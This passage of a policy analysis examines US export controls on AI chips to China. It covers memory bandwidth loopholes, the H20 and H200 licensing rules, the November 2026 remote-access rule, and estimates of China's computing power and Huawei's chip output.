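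IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. The government could add memory bandwidth to the metrics it uses to decide which chips to restrict, or it could restrict any data-centre chip that comes with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that is export-controlled when sold separately.

HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between them. The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain HBM in December 2024. These directly affect inference because a fast processor can't make up for slow memory. In the example above, if the H20 had one terabyte a second of memory bandwidth instead of four, it would write 14 tokens a second for a single user instead of 57. Training chips need HBM too, so a shortage limits how many useful AI chips a country can make for either purpose. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel,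 Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck for the Chinese company Huawei's AI chips. But the December 2024 controls had leaked almost six months early, and IFP reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. The controls also didn't cover HBM already attached to an exportable chip such as the H20.

In April 2025, soon after IFP published its case, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted H20 exports on the grounds that they broke the supercomputer rule. In July the government allowed them again. Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* describes American officials as more or less admitting that they did so because the H20 was a weakened product and they wanted to hold Huawei back. It also raises the question of whether earlier technical limits still applied, including a memory bandwidth limit of 1.4 terabytes a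 second. The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times that limit.

### Old chips, scattered sites

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange their results, so they need fast links and usually sit in one place. Requests to a finished model are independent, so a company can put copies of the model in a hundred buildings and send each user to any one of them. It can also use chips that are too old or too poorly connected for training. Ord therefore expects export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI as inference grows more important.

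Somala gave evidence for this view, although he favours controls. Many Chinese companies bought chips in 2023 to train their own models and then gave up. Some of the "10,000-GPU clusters" they advertised were really separate groups of chips in different places, which work poorly for training but can be used for inference. He estimated that a chip one generation old does 60 to 70 percent as much inference as a current one, because memory had improved much more slowly than arithmetic. When generating text, chips typically use about 10 percent of their arithmetic speed, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training.

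That estimate was reasonable for the chips of the time. The A100, released in 2020, has about 60 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth. But the H100 has a little over 40 percent of the B200's, so the gap between generations has widened. That fits Epoch AI's finding that capacity for agents' work is growing faster than raw arithmetic speed.

The next table shows how many older chips it takes to match one 72-chip GB200 rack in arithmetic and in memory bandwidth.

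| Chip | To match the rack's 8-bit arithmetic | To match its memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 577 | 288 |
| H100 | 182 | 169 |
| H20 | 1,216 | 144 |
| H200 | 182 | 120 |

So someone with enough old chips can do the same work, and electricity is a small part of the extra cost. At 400 watts each, 577 A100s draw about 145 kilowatts more than the rack's 72 chips. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about \$15 an hour, while renting a rack's worth of chips cost about \$650 an hour in late November 2026. The extra power could still be a problem where data centres can't get it, but that may not apply to China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that China has so much energy that fully powered data centres stand empty, and that it can simply use more of its weaker chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, objected that Huang contradicts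 himself. Huang argues that Nvidia's sales would not affect how much computing power China has, but also that they would decide whether Chinese developers stay with Nvidia's software.

Long contexts make chips in separate servers much less useful. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes of memory, and each user with a context of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 more. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 60 such users, or between seven and eight per chip. A GB200 rack has room for about 40 per chip, partly because its chips have more memory and partly because all 72 share one copy of the model. Holding as many long contexts as the rack would take about 390 H20s in separate servers, but only 140 if fast links let them share one copy too. It would take about 750 A100s in separate servers, or 170 with fast links.

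These figures also understate the problem for larger models. A model with five trillion weights, stored the same way, would not fit in an eight-chip server. Scattered chips therefore work well for chatbots and other short tasks on medium-sized models, but poorly for long agent runs on the largest ones. Better algorithms could change this. Somala notes that DeepSeek found a way to shrink the stored results by more than 90 percent, which lets old chips handle longer contexts.

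Somala also claimed that efficiency could cancel out the hardware gap. If controls left China with a fifteenth of the hardware but its models ran 30 times more efficiently, it could do twice as much inference as the United States. The 30-fold figure resembles the gap between R1's and o1's prices, but prices don't show how much computing each model used. Such a lead would also last only if Chinese developers kept their methods secret and nobody else found them, and DeepSeek didn't keep its methods secret.

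### Would a ban only help Huawei?

The strongest objection to an H20 ban is that Chinese companies would buy from Huawei instead. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued that controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers and a market in which to do it. ITIF wrote that analysts expected Huawei's 910C to perform as well as the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. The controls also cost American companies money they would have spent on developing better chips. Nvidia expected to lose \$5.5 billion from the H20 restrictions.

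But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls. By ITIF's own figures, the government set up a fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, another of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Controls may have sped this effort up, but China would probably have continued it whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell.

The short-run effect of a ban depends on why Huawei doesn't make more chips. If it lacks customers, each H20 Nvidia sells takes a sale from Huawei, and a ban helps Huawei grow. If it lacks memory or manufacturing capacity, it will sell everything it can make with or without a ban, and H20s add to China's total. In 2025 the evidence suggested that supply was the limit. According to Somala, Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its 910C chips that year and 300,000 of the older 910B. IFP put the 910C at about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, or half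 of the H20's. Even if all 400,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 200,000 H20s, compared with the 1.3 million on order. If ITIF's analysts were right that the 910C matched the H100, the figure would be about 330,000.

ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with the former State Department official Chris McGuire, also argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. But guaranteed customers make it easier to finance new factories, so the substitution argument is stronger over five or ten years than over one or two. ITIF itself supports controls on the machines that make advanced chips, arguing that the machines are easier to control than the chips. Such controls limit the supply of Chinese-made inference chips without giving up Nvidia's sales.

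Somala gave a different reason to act early. Old chips remain useful for inference longer than for training, so a stockpile built before a ban lasts longer. By that logic, each year of H20 sales weakened any later ban for several years.

### H200s for China

The government then eased controls on chips well beyond the H20's capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Until then, the bureau refused licences for advanced chips to China by default. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

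The bureau adopted memory bandwidth as a measure, as IFP had asked, but used it to limit how far it loosened the rules. The limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, one of the rule's two examples, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The other example, Nvidia's H200, has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the H20, nearly 50 percent more memory and almost seven times the arithmetic speed, so it is better at both reading and writing. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

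The rule also caps volume. For each product, a seller may export to China and Macau no more than half of the total it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If American customers had bought a million H200s, for example, China could get 500,000. Those chips would match the arithmetic speed of more than 2,700 GB200 racks, about twice what all the software engineers who use AI daily would need if they used as many tokens per person as Meta's employees. At that level, China would still have far less total computing power than the United States, but the cap would hardly limit any single use of AI that a government cared about.

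The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for one, a condition that could matter more when chips are scarce. Because the chip must already have been on sale in the United States, Nvidia can't use this route for a new model made only for China, like the H20.

Under the January rule, a Chinese data centre that rents out its chips must limit its customers' access for both training and inference, to keep out military users. But some conditions apply only to training. For example, the data centre needs the bureau's permission to pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. This does not restrict a company that uses its H200s only to run an open-weight model, because it has no new weights to pass on.

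### The November rule on remote access

Companies didn't have to import chips to use them. The bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The January rule left this option open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals in a month when the government loosened restrictions on H200 sales while Congress took more interest in restricting remote access.

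The rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 757 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A licence is also required if a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving such customers above the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

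According to some summaries, the rule makes remote access itself an export. Wiley reads it more narrowly, as limiting the old exception without abolishing it. The rule works mainly through the supply of chips, so an operator that needs no more American chips has less to lose by ignoring it.

The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that it wants the rule to stop companies from getting around the existing controls. The summary of the rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says that the restrictions will make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models, but doesn't mention inference.

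Yet the rule limits the amount of computing power, whatever the customer uses it for. The only exemption in the summary is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. Morrison Foerster's account of the new section includes no exemption for inference either. The rule therefore appears to cover a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s to run a chatbot, just as it would cover one that rents them to train a model.

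In practice, the rule is likely to restrict training more than inference. It adds up the computing power in "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. A company training a model on 7,000 H100s needs them connected, which puts it over the threshold. For inference, it could instead rent 700 from each of ten unrelated operators, run a copy of its model at each and assign every customer to one copy. This may be why SemiAnalysis, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), thinks Chinese developers may train at home and run inference abroad.

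How well this would work depends on how the bureau counts computing power. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the limit covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, ten customers would have to share it, and sites with room left under the limit would soon become hard to find. A company that shifted work automatically between its ten sites might also turn them into linked data centres.

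### Just under the threshold

The threshold counts only arithmetic performance, so the amount of inference a customer can do depends heavily on which chips they choose. The table shows how many chips of each kind stay within 12 million TPP.

| Chip | Number allowed | Total memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Total memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 200 | 1,600 | 57 |
| GB200 | 300 | 2,400 | 56 |
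| H100 | 757 | 2,600 | 61 |
| MI325X | 573 | 3,400 | 147 |
| H200 | 757 | 3,600 | 107 |

For the same TPP, H200s provide more than twice the memory bandwidth of GB300s and nearly twice the memory. A customer who mainly wants to generate long answers is better off renting the older H200s, although they need more space and power. The November rule therefore has the same weakness that let the H20 through, because it leaves out memory bandwidth, which the January rule had included ten months earlier.

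With GB200s, the customer gets about four racks. By the estimates in the previous section, four racks running Kimi K2.6 could serve 41,000 people, about half as many as Meta employs, if each used a million output tokens a day with inputs of 25,000 tokens. With shorter inputs, the racks could answer ten requests a day from each of nearly 14 million people, with 1,000 tokens of output per request. Both figures assume that use is spread evenly over the day. At busy hours the racks could serve perhaps a third as many people. They could also finish about 3,400 long agent jobs a day, each with a million tokens of output and inputs of 128,000 tokens, before any saving from caching.

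The same chips could do much less in training. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would need more than five years to do 10²⁶ operations, roughly the upper limit for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. They could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so 757 of them would take about five months.

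The threshold is therefore low enough to keep a customer from training frontier models or running agents for a whole economy, but a customer could stay under it and still run enough agents for a large company or a government agency. It is strict compared with earlier rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, an amount it treated as posing no significant security risk, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. That rule never came into force, and the November rule formally withdrew it. A much lower threshold would restrict more inference, but it would also cover thousands of ordinary business customers, and someone with one dangerous question could still get it answered with a single rack.

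### Inference without renting chips

The November rule covers data centres outside the United States. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Congress is considering further bills, including one on remote access.

A customer can also avoid renting chips by paying to use a model over the internet. The model's owner runs the inference on its own chips and sends back only the answers. Chip controls do little to prevent this, so a government that wants to stop it has to restrict access to the model. In the United States, the November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on exporting model weights. But earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that restricted foreigners' access to one of its models, including access over the internet,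 as McGuire described on ChinaTalk. Such a restriction can block even a single question, which no limit on chips could do, but it works only while the weights stay secret. Once someone steals or publishes them, the government can again control only the chips.

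## What has happened in China under the controls?

China is the closest thing to a real test of whether a chip shortage limits a rival with good models. Its developers publish some of the world's best open-weight models, and the United States has restricted their access to chips for four years. The test is messy because Chinese companies have found other ways to use American chips and Beijing has refused some of those chips.

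### How much computing power China has

Analysts estimate China's supply by adding up the AI chips made there, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. They express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. In an October 2026 report, IFP put the total at 4.6 million by the end of the year, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). Chinese companies rented about 24 percent of that abroad, in Malaysia and elsewhere, and got another 22 percent from smuggled chips. Chinese-made chips and legal imports would supply the other 54 percent, or about 2.5 million.

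OpenAI alone had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the whole of China has less than three times what OpenAI had a year earlier. Still, measured by 8-bit arithmetic, China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents equal about 25,000 GB200 racks. That is 18 times what all the software engineers who use AI daily would need if they used it as much as Meta's employees do. China has enough chips for that kind of everyday use, even after setting many aside for training. A shortage would affect training large models, running long agent jobs and serving a very large population at once.

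Each part of the estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. IFP's share is 22 percent, but its total includes chips rented abroad, which Epoch AI's appears to leave out. Without rented chips, IFP's share is 29 percent.

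Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reached a similar estimate from supply-chain data, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million chips if they were all H100s, which need roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. But that gap also includes ordinary servers that passed legally through other countries, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them.

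The amount of rented computing is even harder to estimate, because cloud companies don't publish it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. IFP's figure of about 1 million is close to the bottom of that range. If the true figure were 3 million, China's total would be about 6.5 million, and nearly half of it would be rented. Chinese companies would then have been less short of computing before November 2026 than IFP thought, but they would have more to lose from the new limits on renting.

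ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counted chips, including those rented abroad, and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion piece estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work and also got 2.8 million. The second estimate adds only limited support because its author already knew the first result and admitted to a lot of guessing.

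Before the November rule, IFP expected China's total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with rented computing growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. Renting would have supplied more than two fifths of the growth. If Chinese companies lost all their rented computing and everything else grew as expected, they would still have 6 million, about 30 percent more than their total at the end of 2026.

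### Training abroad, inference at home

Data-centre staff told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many AI companies trained their models abroad and ran inference in China (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, republished by Wallstreetcn, August 2026). The companies considered the chips inside China good enough for inference. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 more chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle, according to China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026).

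The November rule on remote access therefore threatens training first. It may also reverse the arrangement, as SemiAnalysis expects, with companies spreading inference across small foreign sites and keeping their chips in China for training.

Most of the reported damage is to the development of new models. According to 정, Zhipu (Z.ai) has had trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign computing. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*).

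The new rule can't be the main cause of Zhipu's trouble. It took effect only on the 19th, and a company that plans to release a model in November has normally done most of the training by then. Reuters had also reported a week earlier that Chinese companies were scrambling for foreign computing capacity, so they were already short of training chips under the older, looser rules.

A delayed model doesn't show that its developer is short of computing power for inference. Moonshot can keep serving its current model while it works on the next one, and anyone who has downloaded the current model's weights can serve it too.

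### Serving users

The most direct sign of a shortage of computing power for deployment comes from DeepSeek. In November 2026, users in China reported that the company had begun to cut off long conversations, cap daily use and limit the length of inputs for people who don't pay. DeepSeek was reportedly trying to save scarce computing power (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

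One would expect these limits from a company short of memory on its chips, because ending one long conversation can free enough memory for many short ones.

But the limits don't show how much export controls contributed. Free users will use more than a company wants to give them even when chips are plentiful, and DeepSeek could have bought or rented more computing if those users had brought in money. Anthropic, which no export control stops from buying chips, also reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours in 2026. Still, a Maybank analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues said DeepSeek would have to wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, a problem Anthropic doesn't have. The analyst expected start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent chips from larger rivals.

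Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips, which are still legal to export. China Money Network describes these chips as suited to simpler work and reports advance orders for more than two million of the new RTX Pro 5500, for delivery after 2026. Companies would not choose these chips to train a large model if better ones were available, so orders on this scale suggest that they want more inference capacity than they can get from data-centre chips. Chinese regulators were still examining whether the companies needed the chips.

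The newest Chinese models are also harder to serve. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The weights alone need the memory of 15 H20 chips, or almost two eight-chip servers. The older Kimi K2.6 fits in one such server with memory left over.

Chinese developers don't need their own chips to reach users abroad, because any company with Nvidia chips can download a model's weights and sell access to it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American computing infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. This brings the models users and influence, but the company that owns the chips earns most of the revenue. Hosting abroad also doesn't help the Chinese government with uses it wants to keep secret or run at home.

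### What Huawei can supply

By the autumn of 2025, Chinese chips had begun to run inference for some of the country's best open-weight models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) named chips from Cambricon and Huawei's Ascend line, and said that developers were training a few models on domestic chips too. DeepSeek and Zhipu have since started building data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips, according to China Money Network.

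Huawei's chips suit inference better than their arithmetic speed suggests. The company has put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems into operation, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Each system links 384 of Huawei's 910C chips and has about 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of a GB200 rack. A thousand of them could in principle do the work of about 2,100 GB200 racks when writing answers, but would match fewer when reading long inputs. Fast links between the chips also let many of them share one copy of a model, so even Kimi K3 would fit easily. However, each system uses more than five times as many chips as a GB200 rack.

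Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100. Tom's Hardware places one version, the 950PR, higher, between the H100 and the more powerful H200, but also calls it 2.8 times as fast as the H20. If the 2.8 refers to arithmetic, which the H20 does at 15 percent of the H100's speed, the 950PR does arithmetic at 42 percent of the H100's speed, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

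China's output of AI chips is growing fast from a low base. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, 86 percent more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Counted as half an H100 each, those chips add about 290,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 percent of IFP's total for the country. Nvidia still had 34 percent of shipments by IDC's count. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that Chinese suppliers would capture nearly 90 percent of the market in 2026, but it counted only high-end chips. IDC's figure for Nvidia probably includes many weaker chips that companies are still allowed to import.

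Demand for AI chips in China is strong. China Money Network puts the supply of Chinese companies' AI chips at 3.5 million in 2026, including about a million made overseas, against demand for more than 5 million. Even the supply figure may be too high, since IDC counts only 1.33 million chips shipped by companies other than Nvidia in the first half of the year. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad in September because it couldn't meet demand at home.

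Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It identifies HBM, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, as the main bottleneck, and estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Processors are less of a problem. SemiAnalysis's Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all of its suitable factory capacity for them. It won't, because phones and other products need the same factories, and SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, was already running at 98 percent of capacity in November. But China could shift production towards AI processors much faster than it can learn to make enough HBM.

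### The evidence against a severe shortage

IFP found that the best Chinese models were only about 6.5 months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than the difference in computing power would suggest. IFP estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, according to ServerNews. By RAND's figure, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. If Chinese developers lagged in proportion to their shortage of computing power, they would need four halvings, or 32 months, to match an American model.

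IFP attributed much of this to distillation, including from other developers' models. The Chinese government rejects the American accusation that its companies maliciously distill others' models. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader for much less than the leader spent, but the follower needs continued access to the leader's outputs.

The 16-fold figure is also a national total, and no developer uses a whole country's chips for one model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argued that the key question is whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to match American training runs, and that about 100,000 would be enough. This is a good reason not to judge a race in model quality by national totals, but the total still matters for deployment because the number of users and agents a country can serve depends on it.

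Chinese developers have also learned to get more from each chip. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that the developers made their models more efficient partly by trading some accuracy for speed and lower cost. It cites a Brookings commentary that attributes this focus on efficiency to export restrictions and a shortage of finance. In April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese companies lack capital as well as computing power.

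A shortage of money, as well as of chips, could be limiting Chinese AI companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together could spend around \$104 billion on all investments in 2026, according to China Money Network, less than half of what Amazon alone planned to spend. But spending figures can't settle which shortage matters more, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants will also spend less.

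The oldest evidence of spare capacity is that AI chips were cheap to rent in China, as Chris Miller pointed out around the turn of 2025. But reasoning models and agents had not yet spread, and those rents are weak evidence about a market in which buyers wait a year for new chips. More recently, leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute.

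The Chinese government has made the shortage worse by withholding approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report from early November that Kok and colleagues cite. Those chips would have increased China's computing power by about 13 percent, based on IFP's estimate of the total. They would have helped even more with inference, because their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 5,000 GB200 racks. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China since the United States agreed to allow sales in December 2025.

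Beijing was evidently willing to give up a lot of computing power to get its companies to buy Chinese chips. Either it didn't think the shortage was urgent, or it considered dependence on Nvidia the greater danger. In both cases, American policy is a weaker explanation for how few chips Chinese companies have. But the refusal came before the November rule, when those companies could still rent better chips abroad.

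### The first weeks of the November rule

It is too early to measure the new rule's effects. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them, so much of the computing that the rule targets may still be running. Companies have so far offered mostly forecasts, such as Tencent's warning about Hunyuan. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company could scale back its long-term data centre plans.

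Investment has reacted faster. Banks paused work on a \$480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, according to Kok and colleagues. Damac, an Emirati company that has supplied computing to Alibaba, cancelled a \$49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to 정. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop all server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, although the rule allows shipments under licence. These decisions reduce the computing available to Chinese companies in 2027 and later, but hardly affect how much they have now.

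Even a clear slowdown next year would be hard to attribute to export controls. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind and blames both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If developers lose access to American chips and the outputs of American models in the same months, it won't be possible to tell from a longer lag which loss caused it. The longer lag may also not appear until well into 2027, because companies will have done much of the training for models released in the next few months on computing power they already had.

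### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, sets out two scenarios for the gap in computing power between the United States and China. It measures the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. In the other, the American government strictly enforces limits on remote access, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, one in which China struggles to expand its own chip production and one in which it succeeds.

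| Scenario | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group says that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 6 to 12. If American computing power were unchanged, Chinese companies would have half as much as they otherwise would. Half of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents that IFP expected for the end of 2027 is 4.4 million, slightly less than China's estimated total at the end of 2026. The two organisations may count differently, but the comparison suggests that even strict enforcement would leave China's computing power roughly flat during 2027.

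Gundlach and colleagues roughly estimate that, with the same chips and better algorithms, Chinese companies could still produce about three times as many inference results of today's quality a year later. But they would fall behind in contests, such as the race to improve AI itself. In the simple contest model from earlier, falling from a sixth to a twelfth of the rival's computing cuts the chance of winning from 1 in 7 to 1 in 13.

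By 2030, Chinese chip production matters about as much as American policy. Strict enforcement raises the ratio from 5 to 17 if production is weak, but only from 3 to 5 if production is strong. If strict enforcement caused Chinese production to succeed, as critics of the controls predict, the ratio in 2030 would therefore be 5, the same as with renting and weak production. The United States would have a larger lead only in the years before.

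That outcome requires the extra demand for Chinese chips to increase supply. In 2026 it mostly couldn't, since Huawei already had more orders than it could fill and lacked HBM. Over four years, though, guaranteed customers could pay for new memory factories. The success of those factories depends partly on which machines China can buy, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that Washington is considering further limits on both chipmaking equipment and AI memory. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely course lies between its two scenarios, with the United States never fully committing to either policy while China keeps building its own industry.
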